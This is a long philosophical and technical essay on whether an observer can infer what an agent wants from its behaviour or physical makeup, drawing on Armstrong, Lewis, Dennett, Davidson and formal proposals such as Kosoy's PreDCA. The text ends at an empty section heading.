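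Kokotajlo then points out that the proofs leave open whether the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the behaviour. Suppose the creature lives among thousands of ponds. A list of its moves would be enormous, while "it wants water and takes the shortest route" is a single line. The shortest description of the indifferent creature's habit might then be "it always does what a thirsty creature taking the shortest route would do", which is longer because it contains the explanation it is supposed to replace. Kokotajlo argues only that Armstrong and Mindermann have given little evidence against the intended pair being the simplest, and does not himself believe that it is.

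He adds an example in which simplicity seems to work well. A man gives little to charity, does so conspicuously, and chooses ineffective causes. He may care about the poor but have a separate weakness that explains each of these facts, or he may want people to think that he cares. Many people would accept the second explanation because it is simpler.

Armstrong answers that the intended pair must account for the behaviour and also imply, for every situation, how far the action falls short of the best one. Its shortest description must therefore be at least about as long as the shortest program that produces both the policy and this catalogue of biases. Kokotajlo objects that this assumes what Armstrong needs to show. A short description can imply a great deal, as the line about the shortest route does, and if the intended pair is the simplest source of the behaviour, it also gives the catalogue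 without making the description longer. Armstrong accepts that this is possible, but thinks it less likely because nobody has found a simple way to derive the biases from behaviour. This part of the exchange neither proves nor refutes the conjecture.

Armstrong's other, stronger answer is that even if simplicity ruled out the degenerate pairs, it would not distinguish the intended pair from its reversal. Kokotajlo replies that a pointless double negation can be added to any theory, and scientists still prefer the version without it. But the reversal need not add anything. "It wants to be at the water and finds the best plan" becomes "it wants to be in the shade and finds the worst plan", which is no longer than the original.

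In physics, choosing between theories that make identical predictions is harmless. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. An engineer could use either theory and build the same satellite. But if a creature's behaviour fits both the theory that it is thirsty and the theory that it hates water, a helper who chose between them as if the choice didn't matter could do the creature great harm.

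Rohin Shah, a machine-learning researcher who joined the exchange, argues that predicting behaviour does not require splitting it into a planner and a reward function, just as predicting events does not require the correct split between laws and initial conditions. The split matters for questions about what would happen if one part changed and the other stayed the same. Shah thinks that if favouring simplicity does yield laws that answer such questions correctly, that is because the universe really runs on simple laws that stay the same whatever the initial conditions. But he would be astonished if people really had a reward function in their heads that they were trying to maximise.

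If Shah is right, the physics comparison fails, and without a reward function in the head, there is no hidden quantity for the observer to miss. Armstrong agrees that the split into planner and reward is not a natural fact about the world. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he describes attributing preferences as a stance people take to satisfy those preferences, whereas Dennett attributes beliefs and desires to predict behaviour. On this view, a complete record of behaviour leaves values open partly because there may be nothing more definite to know.

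### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

People still judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which go beyond a preference for simplicity and do not come from observation. Such an assumption favours one pair of planner and reward function over another even though both produce the same behaviour.

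A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes someone who drinks coffee every day and has never taken heroin. One observer concludes that she would rather not depend on coffee and drinks it out of weakness. Another concludes that she wants heroin, because she would happily keep taking it once she had tried it, and that her failure to start is a mistake. With suitable models of her irrationality, both observers can predict everything she does. Almost everybody would reject the second conclusion, but they would be relying on a view about which kinds of behaviour express what a person really wants.

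Armstrong considers several such assumptions in *Normative assumptions*. An observer could trust expressions of regret, treating "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it" as evidence of a mistake. More generally, the observer could ask people what they want. But people lie and deceive themselves, and a database that labels some of their answers as lies is itself a set of human answers.

Another standard comes from logic, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. By this standard alone, a man who chooses cereal over curry at breakfast and curry over cereal at lunch would be irrational. Nobody thinks he is, because the time of day affects what people want to eat. Armstrong concludes that a theory of rationality is mainly a theory of what doesn't matter.

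He illustrates this with three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the original, people offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. In the second, the seller compliments or insults them first, and Armstrong would bet that they offer more after a compliment. In the third, they also know that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. The change in behaviour might be the same each time, but he would call it a bias when the cause is a random number and perfectly rational when people's reputations are at stake, with the private insult somewhere in between. The difference comes from the stories people tell about themselves, which treat pride and shame as real motives but not random numbers.

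A reader of the essay adds that even losing money repeatedly does not prove irrationality. Economists often expose a bias by describing a series of trades that would drain the victim's savings. But someone who enjoyed making those trades would be paying for entertainment. Calling the trades a mistake assumes that people don't care about the trades themselves.

Researchers who infer rewards in practice also make assumptions of this kind, though usually about the planner, and what they can learn depends on how much they assume. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average shortfall eventually disappears, the observer can learn the agent's preferred action in each state but nothing general about how it ranks the other actions. If the observer makes the usual assumption that worse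 mistakes are rarer, the observer can recover the rewards themselves, with an error that depends on how often the agent visits each state.

The danger is that the assumption is false. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that for a very wide class of models of behaviour, arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy are enough to remove any guarantee of an accurate result. Researchers try to reduce such errors by adding known biases to the model by hand or by learning the model from data (*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah discusses his attempt to learn people's biases and goals together.

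Learning the planner requires examples in which somebody already knows the goal. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a system on pairs of behaviour and known rewards so that it could infer rewards directly from new behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from arbitrarily bad demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The system needs no theory of rationality, but it works only if the new behaviour comes from the same kind of agent as the training behaviour. Its normative assumptions are in the reward labels, which an observer of an unfamiliar creature would not have.

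Sometimes a single goal is obvious enough to assume. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a player serving in a game, whose reward is 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Assuming this reward, the observer can use the player's choices to infer the player's beliefs instead, given some restrictions on what those beliefs might be.

### Looking inside the agent

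All the impossibility results concern knowledge of what an agent does in every circumstance. *Learning human preferences*, another of Armstrong's essays, calls this black-box knowledge. White-box knowledge also covers the agent's internal workings. Knowing these changes the problem, because two agents with the same policy can produce it in different ways.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, kings and tens, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her. Judging by the cards, Bob is very unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice stays in the game. Perhaps she wants to win the money and trusts the odds, or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and trusts his confidence.

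Alice's behaviour in this hand fits both wanting money and wanting Bob, but her thought process might fit only one. Suppose an observer could read that process as a program. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when the chance is above one half, the observer can reasonably conclude that she wants money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and stays in when the chance is below one half, the observer can reasonably conclude that she wants Bob.

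In real life, an observer could also watch what Alice does when she glimpses Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that drawing conclusions from this already requires a great many assumptions about people. Without those assumptions, Alice could want Bob and still act like a lover of money in every situation.

Reading the program requires assumptions as well. The observer has to know that the quantity labelled as a chance of winning is Alice's estimate of her chances, and a brain has no such labels. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it would not unless one also had a function that turned a snapshot of the brain into beliefs, preferences and biases.

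Armstrong himself proposes a partial answer. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he would start from simple preferences for one thing over another, each tied to the mental model a person was using when they showed or expressed it. He would then combine these preferences level by level, starting with people's preferences about their own preferences.

This gives the observer something to look for in the brain, but the search still requires assumptions. When Alice imagines what Bob would like for dinner, her brain contains a model of someone who wants a steak, and the observer must not count this as her own wish. A reflex such as pulling a hand away from a flame also steers behaviour, and the observer has to decide whether it expresses a value. Looking inside an agent does not determine which parts of its machinery are wants, but it does narrow the options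 considerably, since an agent that calculates routes to water is visibly different from one that follows a fixed list of moves.

### How much an observer has to assume

Armstrong says that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the degenerate pairs, but that slightly altered versions would then take their place. He thinks that an observer who excluded all of those as well would have more or less specified the right answer by hand.

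A theory of desire can rule out some of the values that behaviour leaves open. The most widely held theory treats desires as dispositions to act. On this theory, a creature that always heads for water cannot hate being there, and the water-hating creature is just the thirsty one misdescribed. The theory therefore conflicts with the claim that a creature could want absolutely anything, whatever it does. But it does not settle the case of the woman who drinks coffee and wishes she didn't, because she has dispositions on both sides and the theory does not determine which of them is the mistake. The theorem matters because of ordinary cases of weakness, habit and self-deception, although the extreme examples make it easy to prove.

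Knowing a creature's history may also help. One participant in the exchange with Kokotajlo suggested that an observer of aliens could use facts about how they evolved and what they said about their values. Armstrong replied that a statement is also an act, and that the observer still has to work out whether the speaker is telling the truth. He and Mindermann also consider treating apparent mistakes as the best choices a limited mind could have made in its ancestors' environment. This would replace many separate assumptions with one, but it works only if the creature's goals roughly match what evolution selects for, which they say is certainly not true of people.

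Natural selection does not favour the thirsty creature over the water-hating one either, because the two behave identically. The same is true of two forest animals that eat the same fruit, one for its colour and the other for its sweetness. An observer who concludes that the creature is thirsty is relying on some principle about how wants, beliefs and actions fit together.

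## The view that physical facts and principles of interpretation settle values

Armstrong and Mindermann treat principles about how wants, beliefs and actions fit together as assumptions that people add to what they observe. Lewis thinks these principles are part of what the words "want" and "believe" mean. He says that people share a rough theory of persons, "a mass of platitudes of common sense", and that a person's state is a desire if it plays the role desires have in that theory.

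Lewis finds two claims in the common-sense theory. The first, a definition, is that something counts as a person's beliefs, desires and meanings only if it more or less conforms to the principles. The second, an empirical claim, is that nearly every human being has a set that does. Nothing guarantees that an unfamiliar creature has such a set. An observer with the full physical record of a jellyfish might find that no interpretation fits well enough for the jellyfish to have desires.

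### Six principles

Two of Lewis's six principles constrain Karl's desires the most. *Rationalization* requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reason to move as he does. Lewis hopes to state this in terms of decision theory, so that whatever Karl does has the highest expected value of the actions open to him at that moment.

*Charity* requires Karl to believe and desire what he ought to. A crude version would give him the interpreter's own beliefs and desires, but Lewis prefers one that allows for the life Karl has led. A single way of learning should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Likewise, a single set of basic values should produce roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with his beliefs. If Karl wears a charm against lightning, he may value his safety as much as anyone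 but have learned something false about charms. The match is only approximate because upbringing can change basic values too; for example, Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel.

The other four principles concern language:

- *Truthfulness* requires Karl and the people he talks to to try to speak truly and to expect the same of one another. If a word of his means that a lion is present, he should want not to say it when there is no lion, and should believe there is one when he hears it.
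- *Generativity* requires a finite set of rules, preferably simple and uniform, to give the meanings of his sentences.
- *Manifestation* requires his beliefs to show in what he could be made to say, unless he has a reason to hide them. Lewis suspects that desires need a similar principle but does not see how to state it.
- The *Triangle* principle requires his beliefs and desires to be the same whether he expresses them in his language or we express them in ours.

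Lewis would first apply Rationalization and Charity to everything Karl does, and only then work out what Karl's words mean. Until then, he would treat Karl's speech like any other movement to be explained. Armstrong's point that a statement is also an act is therefore no objection to this method, because the method does not begin by trusting what Karl says.

### A raised arm

Lewis's example of an action is Karl's arm going up. Suppose Karl is standing at a bus stop as a bus comes. The physical record contains the path of his arm but no statement that he is hailing the bus.

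On the ordinary interpretation, he wants the bus to stop. Suppose he values its stopping at 10 and the effort of raising his arm at −1. He believes the bus will stop with probability 0.9 if he raises his arm and 0.2 if he doesn't. Raising it then has an expected value of $0.9 \times 10 - 1 = 8$, and keeping it down has an expected value of 2, so he has good reason to raise it.

The table compares this interpretation with three others.

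| What Karl wants and believes | Gives him reason to raise his arm | Beliefs fit his evidence | Desires fit familiar basic values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the bus to stop; thinks a raised arm stops it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wants the bus to pass; thinks a raised arm stops it | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Wants the bus to pass; thinks a raised arm sends it on | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Wants each of his movements for its own sake | Yes | Yes | No |

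The second interpretation resembles the creature that hates water and always finds the worst plan. If a stop is worth −10 to Karl, raising his arm has an expected value of −10 and keeping it down has a value of −2, so Rationalization excludes this interpretation.

In the third interpretation, Karl also has the two probabilities the wrong way round, so raising his arm is worth −3 and keeping it down is worth −9. This gives him good reason to raise it. But he has seen hundreds of buses stop for raised arms, and no sensible way of learning leads from that evidence to his belief, so charity about beliefs rules out this interpretation.

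The fourth interpretation gives Karl impeccable beliefs and a reason for everything he does. Of Lewis's two main principles, only charity counts against it, and only because of the desires it gives him.

### Karl's mistakes

If Karl always had to do what seemed best to him, he could never act against his wishes. Lewis's principles have to hold only for the most part, so they allow some error. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) allows more by interpreting Karl's whole kind instead of Karl alone.

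Lewis compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator. A hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. If the state does something else in one defective calculator, Lewis thinks that calculator still has the number in register 17 when it is in that state. In the same way, Karl may want fame because he is in the state that works as a desire for fame in people generally, even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that desire.

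Lewis's account helps an observer recognise mistakes that a record of one creature's behaviour cannot reveal. Suppose a certain brain state normally sends members of a species to water, and an injured member is in that state but stays in the shade. On this account, the injured member wants water but fails to get it.

However, Karl's desires then depend partly on what happens in other people, which Lewis admits goes against the intuition that they are his own. He reduces this problem by requiring exceptions to be rare. He also concedes that it may be unclear which group is Karl's kind, and that human brains may differ so much that the relevant group contains only Karl and other ways he might have been. An observer with a single specimen of an unknown species would have the same trouble, since they could not tell whether its odd behaviour was typical.

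### Translation and charity

Lewis's problem grew out of W. V. O. Quine's work on translation. In Quine's best-known example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and agrees to the word whenever a rabbit is present. "Rabbit" fits this behaviour, but so does "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. The translator might point to the ear and the foot and ask whether they are the same gavagai. But the phrase that seems to mean "the same as" might mean "part of the same rabbit as".

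Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that once scientists adopt one of several physical theories that fit the evidence, that theory fixes the facts about trees. In his view, two translators who accept the same theory and agree on every physical fact can still translate the speaker differently. Since Quine thought that the physical facts fix all the facts, he concluded that no fact makes either translation the correct one.

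The rabbit example makes little difference to values, because the same catch would satisfy a hunter who wants a rabbit and one who wants undetached rabbit parts. Lewis accepts this kind of indeterminacy about the meanings of words within sentences. The same indeterminacy about whole desires would matter much more.

Quine's student Donald Davidson thought that an interpreter has to work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs at the same time. If a woman calls emeralds "blue", she may mean green by the word, or she may mean blue and be wrong about emeralds. Davidson held that no fact makes one reading correct and the other wrong, as long as the interpreter sticks to one of them. He, too, thought that charity is a condition of understanding anyone, because an interpreter can begin only by assuming that the speaker is mostly reasonable.

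*Finding Value in Davidson* (2020) explains that Davidson applied a similar principle to desires. Suppose a woman calls burns and broken bones "good" but takes great care to avoid them. It makes far more sense to suppose that her word "good" means bad than that she loves injuries but consistently fails to get them.

### Natural properties

Lewis later faced a more radical challenge from Hilary Putnam, who argued that words can be matched with things in countless ways that keep every sentence of a theory true. Adding a rule about which match is correct does not help, because the words in the rule also need interpreting.

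Lewis answered that some properties are more *natural* than others, whatever anyone says about them, and that a correct interpretation favours the natural ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to green things until a certain time and to blue things afterwards. Until that time, someone who means grue by "green" talks exactly like everyone else. The time could always be later, so past behaviour can't rule out every version of this interpretation. Lewis's preference for natural properties rules them all out, because grue things are not all of a kind in the way that pieces of gold are.

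The same preference can exclude perverse desires. A man who has always chosen green apples could want green apples or grue ones, and the preference favours green. It resembles a preference for short descriptions, except that the world determines what counts as simple, so nobody has to choose a programming language first. This is a large claim about the world, and Lewis treats the naturalness of a property as a fact that nothing further explains.

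Appealing to natural properties helps less when the candidate values are all ordinary. The commuter who gets off her bus early may want exercise, solitude or a look at the river. None of these is contrived in the way that grue is, so an observer needs some other way to choose among them.

Perverse interpretations are still part of the debate. In *Reply to critics*, Williams begins his answer to one critic with a "twisted interpretation" of the concepts of an imaginary woman called Sally.

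### The intentional stance

An observer who takes what Dennett calls the *intentional stance* treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that really having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable in this way.

His basic rule for desires is to attribute those the agent ought to have. For people, he starts with survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. Wanting these needs no further reason, but a bizarre or harmful desire needs a special explanation. Language lets people have much more specific desires, such as wanting a two-egg mushroom omelette with a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy. But it can also make desires seem more definite than they are. For example, someone who asks for baked beans would be surprised if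 the waiter asked how many, because they have no particular number in mind.

Dennett argues that anyone may choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. In his view, the Martians' ability to calculate human affairs particle by particle therefore doesn't show that our desires exist only for observers too limited to do without them. The Martians also can't avoid the stance. A Martian who enters a prediction contest with a human already treats his opponent as someone who has beliefs and wants to win. Even if he ignored human minds, he would have to see himself and his fellow Martians as agents in order to theorise and communicate.

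Dennett's test can rule out the interpretation that Karl wants each of his movements for its own sake. An observer would have to know how Karl was about to move before working out what he wanted, so the interpretation would predict nothing. Unlike charity about desires, this argument does not assume that Karl shares anyone's values.

The test also becomes more demanding as a creature becomes more complicated. Dennett begins with a thermostat, to which one might attribute a belief that the room is too cold and a desire to warm it. The same mechanism could just as well control a water tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it makes its states about heat. Suppose the thermostat could also see people shivering, listen to reports of the temperature, check the weather stripping and buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. It could no longer do its job in a water tank, and far fewer interpretations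 would fit it. Dennett thinks that for a sufficiently complex system, we can find only one interpretation in practice, though others always remain possible in principle.

This weakens arguments from toy examples. A creature that only moves between water and shade is nearly as simple as the first thermostat, so we should expect many sets of wants to fit it. But Dennett assumes that the agent is roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, that any wants fit any behaviour, does not need this assumption, so it applies to complicated creatures too.

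### Two interpretations that predict equally well

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, and they bet on what she will do. Sometimes both are right or both are wrong, and when their predictions differ, each wins about as often as the other. Each treats his failures as noise, and nothing in the results shows either of them how to improve.

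Suppose they bet on 100 yes-or-no choices and each predicts 85 correctly. By Dennett's definition, data contain a real pattern if some description of them, including any exceptions, is shorter than an item-by-item copy. A copy of Ella's choices takes 100 bits. Identifying 15 exceptions takes

$$\log_2 \binom{100}{15} \approx 58 \text{ bits},$$

so each interpretation describes a real pattern if it takes less than about 40 bits to state. If the two interpretations are equally long, neither prediction nor simplicity favours either one.

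Their differences could still be serious. Brown might predict that Ella will take her own life, and Jones that she will not. If she does, Dennett argues, this does not make Brown's interpretation true, because he was wrong on other occasions when Jones was right. Her brain would have given signs just beforehand, but an observer who relied on them would be using physics rather than interpreting her. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which beliefs and desires are really hers. Some interpretations are still plainly wrong, and their defenders have to keep inventing excuses, such as that Ella mistook the bullets in a gun for chocolates.

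Davidson accepts that rival interpretations can be equally good, but compares them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which are two ways of stating the same temperature. Dennett thinks the comparison fails because Brown and Jones can make different predictions about Ella, whereas accurate Fahrenheit and Celsius thermometers never differ on whether it is freezing.

Jerry Fodor takes a third position, that beliefs and desires are structures in the brain, which everyday interpretation detects imperfectly. If he is right, Brown or Jones may have the correct account of Ella, and neuroscientists could find out which. Dennett's view implies that no discovery will settle the matter, because neither Brown nor Jones has missed anything.

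Not knowing what someone wants is therefore different from there being no fact about what they want. An observer who has every physical fact about the commuter may not yet have found the interpretation that fits best, and could find it by thinking harder. But if the interpretation that the commuter wants exercise and the interpretation that the commuter wants solitude are tied for best, there is no fact about which one the commuter wants.

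Lewis accepts that when no interpretation satisfies every principle, different compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. He does not say how to weigh the principles against each other, so anyone who wants a computable version of interpretation has to supply the weights. But he does not believe that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that some principle was still missing.

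That makes his position hard to refute. It is reasonable if the missing principle turns out to be one people already rely on, as natural properties may be. But if the principle is added only to break the tie, the physical facts settle Karl's desires only because Lewis refuses to accept any other result.

When several interpretations remain tied for best, Lewis suggests two ways to describe what someone wants. The first includes only what all the tied interpretations share, so we can say only that the commuter wants to walk home. The second includes everything that any of them attributes to her, so she wants both exercise and solitude. Someone who wanted to help her could safely rely on the first.

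### Whose standards

An interpreter who applies the principle of charity starts from his own beliefs and values, so he may interpret every creature as a slightly confused version of himself. *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* raises this worry about Lewis, asking whether we can ever understand other people on their own terms or must always fit their behaviour to our own agendas and preconceptions.

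Lewis grants that what Karl ought to want is only our opinion, and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is a good answer to anyone who wants an interpreter to work without standards. But Lewis is asking what determines Karl's desires, and it is not obvious why our opinion should help determine them. His better reply is that the principle already allows for differences. An interpreter must not attribute to Karl beliefs or desires he has had no reason to acquire, and must attribute to him the errors that anyone with his history would have made.

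Davidson denies that using one's own values makes an interpretation subjective. In her introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Marcia Cavell explains that, for him, it would do so only if we had some idea of what desires are really like apart from interpretation. He thinks we have none, so the best interpretation is as objective as anything about a mind can be. He also argues that people can disagree about values only within a framework of values they share. Fodor could answer that brain structures would give us such an idea of desires and could show a charitable interpretation to be wrong.

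J. Robert G. Williams defends a descendant of Lewis's theory in a 2020 book. According to Pautz's summary of the basic version in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, the correct beliefs and desires to attribute to an agent are those that make most rational sense of her, given her perceptual evidence and her dispositions to act. This definition does not mention the interpreter's opinions, and an interpreter can be wrong about what is rational.

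How many ends rationality rules out depends on what it includes. If it requires only that an agent's desires fit together and that her beliefs fit her evidence, it permits many strange ends, such as making each movement for its own sake. It excludes more of them if it also covers which ends are worth wanting. But then the physical facts settle what an agent wants only in combination with facts about what is worth wanting, and philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist.

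Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. If it raised money, bought boats, mapped the island and started counting, a desire to count sand would explain each step and predict the next. A strict principle of charity would count against this interpretation because no familiar basic values lead to such a desire, but that seems to be a fault in the principle. Lewis can avoid this problem by letting the agent's behaviour outweigh charity about desires. Charity would then matter mainly for breaking ties left by other principles. Breaking ties in favour of familiar values is probably safe among humans, who share a biology and much of their upbringing, but an observer of creatures from another planet would have much less reason to trust it.

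## Formal methods for finding agents and goals in a physical model

Lewis knows from the start that he is interpreting Karl, and Brown and Jones know that they are interpreting Ella. But a complete physical description of an unfamiliar planet would list only particles or fields, and an observer would have to work out which of them made up creatures before asking what the creatures wanted. Several researchers have proposed explicit rules for doing this. A computer should in principle be able to follow the rules, so the researchers have to specify things that Lewis could leave open, such as how to weigh simplicity against success.

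### Preferences in a cellular automaton

*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses cellular automata, which are toy universes made of cells. Each cell has one of a few values, such as on or off, and a fixed rule turns the pattern at one moment into the pattern at the next. A picture of such a universe shows only these values. Oesterheld calls the values of any finite set of cells a *structure*, and asks how probable it is that a given structure has a given goal.

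He compares this to studying a very odd organism by putting it in different environments and seeing what it does to them. If it keeps increasing some quantity, that quantity may be one of its goals. But entropy increases almost everywhere, with or without the organism, so an increase in entropy is no sign that the organism wants it. Bayes' theorem captures both points:

$$P(u \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s)}.$$

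Here $s$ is a structure at a particular time, and $u$ is a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible history of the universe. The prior, $P(u)$, is how plausible the goal is before considering the structure, and Oesterheld suggests lowering it for goals that take longer to describe. The likelihood, $P(s \mid u)$, is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise $u$ would have chosen this structure. Dividing by $P(s)$ makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

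A patch of ten on-off cells can contain 1,024 structures. Suppose 512 of them keep a certain cell lit, and two make copies of themselves. An agent that wanted the cell lit could pick any of the 512, so each has a likelihood of 1/512 under that goal. An agent that wanted copies would pick one of the two, so each has a likelihood of 1/2. If a structure does both, its likelihood is 256 times higher under the copying goal. Even if the copying goal takes longer to describe and starts out eight times less probable, it ends up 32 times more probable than the goal of keeping the cell lit.

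The likelihood refers to an imaginary agent who chose the structure. Oesterheld explains that nothing exists in a purely physical world beyond the structure itself, so he deliberately equates a thing's goal with the purpose for which someone would have chosen it. This step is questionable for anyone interested in values. A mousetrap, for example, is very well suited to catching mice but doesn't want to catch them. The purpose that best explains an evolved animal's structure may be to leave descendants, which hardly any animal wants. The formula could then identify what selection favored rather than what the animal values.

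The formula also doesn't identify which structures are agents, because it applies to every finite set of cells, including an animal, the animal's left half, and the animal together with a nearby stone. Oesterheld expects the formula to treat meaningless structures as indifferent to everything, but he admits that trivial agents with trivial preferences might outweigh the rest. Nobody can compute the formula exactly, even for a simulated automaton. He also leaves the prior and the likelihood partly unspecified, since the likelihood depends on unresolved disputes about rational choice.

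### Which computations a universe runs

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which treats agents as programs instead of patterns. An agent is a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. To find agents, an observer therefore has to find out which programs the universe is running. The *bridge transform* is used to calculate which computations physically take place, starting from beliefs about how physics and computation are connected.

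Kosoy explains the basic idea in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The universe is running a program if the physical world would look different had the program given a different output. For example, if a creature's decision program had answered "right" instead of "left" at a fork, the creature would have left footprints leading the other way.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* illustrates the opposite case with arithmetic. If nothing in a universe depends on whether 7 × 9 is 16 or 42, then nobody there has multiplied 7 by 9 on a working calculator or in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

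Whether a program is running can also be a matter of degree. Suppose a lamp would be red with probability 0.9 if the program's output were 1, and with probability 0.3 if it were 0. These two distributions overlap by 0.4, and Kosoy and Appel proved that the program then has at most a 0.4 probability of not running.

"Infra-Bayesian" means reasoning with a set of probability distributions and preparing for the worst of them. The bridge transform needs this kind of uncertainty about a program's output, because someone already certain of the output could not meaningfully ask what would follow from a different one. With ordinary probabilistic beliefs, the transform would imply that nearly every program is always running.

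In this framework, values concern which computations run and what their outputs are. A creature can therefore care about things it never observes, such as a stranger's suffering. A limitation discussed on AXRP is that the framework treats a thing and a simulation of it as equally valuable, so an observer using it could not describe someone as wanting a real forest rather than a perfect simulation of one.

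### Twenty choices

Once the observer has found a program, the next step is to work out what it wants. *PreDCA* concerns Kosoy's proposal for an AI system that would identify the people who created it and infer their goals. The probability that a program has the utility function $U$ is proportional to

$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi}\,[\,U(\pi) \ge U(\text{program})\,]}.$$

$K(U)$ is the description length of the utility function in bits, so the numerator favours simple goals. The denominator is the probability that a randomly chosen policy $\pi$ achieves the goal at least as well as the program does. This probability also gives a score for how capable the program is at pursuing that goal. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the program scores 10 bits.

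Suppose a creature comes to twenty forks and always takes the path that leads to water. A coin-tossing policy would do as well with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, so the creature scores 20 bits as a water-seeker. If the goal of being at water takes 5 bits to describe, its weight in the formula is $2^{15}$.

| Possible goal | Bits to describe it | Bits of coincidence it explains | Weight |
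|---|---|---|---|
| Be at water | 5 | 20 | 32,768 |
| Make exactly these twenty choices | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| No preference | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Avoid water | 6 | 0 | 1/64 |

A reward that just lists the choices accounts for the behaviour perfectly, but it needs one bit for each choice, which is as many bits as it explains. Soto (2022) gives a similar example in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*. Alice picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a varied basket. "Pick red things" is a better account of what she wants than a list of the four items in order.

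The formula thus deals with one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations, the creature that wants to do whatever it does. It also rules out the creature that hates water and always finds the worst plan, because it credits a creature with a goal only when the creature is good at achieving it, not because that explanation is complicated. This is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann would say that Kosoy added it rather than observed it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which sets out Kosoy's research programme, rejects their conclusion that behaviour alone cannot reveal a utility function. The disagreement is partly about whether competence is an extra assumption or part of what it means to have a goal.

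Mistakes are harder to handle. If the creature reaches water at only 17 of the 20 forks, 1,351 of the 1,048,576 possible policies do at least as well, and the goal of being at water has a weight of about 24. Alternatively, the creature may want water except at those three forks, where it wants the other path. Specifying the three forks takes about 10 more bits, but this goal explains all 20 choices, so its weight is about 29. The formula therefore gives almost equal weight to three mistakes and three unusual wishes. Describing the idea of an exception would also take a few bits, which would give mistakes the higher weight, but the exact number of bits depends on the programming language.

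### The choice of random policies

The twenty-choice example assumed that random policies choose by coin toss. A reader of *PreDCA* objected that this assumption leads to absurd results when an agent makes enough choices. Suppose a creature comes to 1,000 forks and reaches water at 900 of them. A coin-tossing policy would reach water at least that often with probability about $2^{-535}$, so a desire for water that takes 5 bits to describe scores 535 − 5 = 530 bits. If the program that makes the creature's choices, including its errors, can be described in 200 bits, then a reward for doing whatever that program does explains all 1,000 choices and scores 1,000 − 200 = 800 bits. The formula would therefore assign the creature the goal of acting exactly as it does.

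Other readers answered that the random policies should come from a distribution that favours short programs. A policy that copies the creature exactly then has a probability of about $2^{-200}$, so the copying reward explains about 200 bits but also takes about 200 bits to describe.

This solves one problem but limits how strong the evidence for any goal can be. If a general planning program takes $c$ bits, then "plan a route to water" takes about $c + 5$ bits. A random policy therefore does as well as the best water-seeker with probability at least about $2^{-(c+5)}$, and the weight of the water goal cannot be much more than $2^c$, no matter how many forks the creature passes. In a programming language with planning built in, $c$ would be close to zero, and even perfect water-seeking would hardly count as evidence of a goal.

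Kosoy has suggested penalizing programs for the time and memory they use as well as for their length. Planning often takes a lot of computation even when a short program can do it, so this could restore the difference between seeking water and following a simple habit. The observer also has to choose how heavily to penalize the use of each resource.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges the broader problem of dependence on the choice of programming language when it discusses an older measure of intelligence, proposed by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Their measure averages an agent's success over all computable environments, giving simple environments more weight. Unlike description length, it can change without any useful limit when the language changes.

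### Several goals that fit equally well

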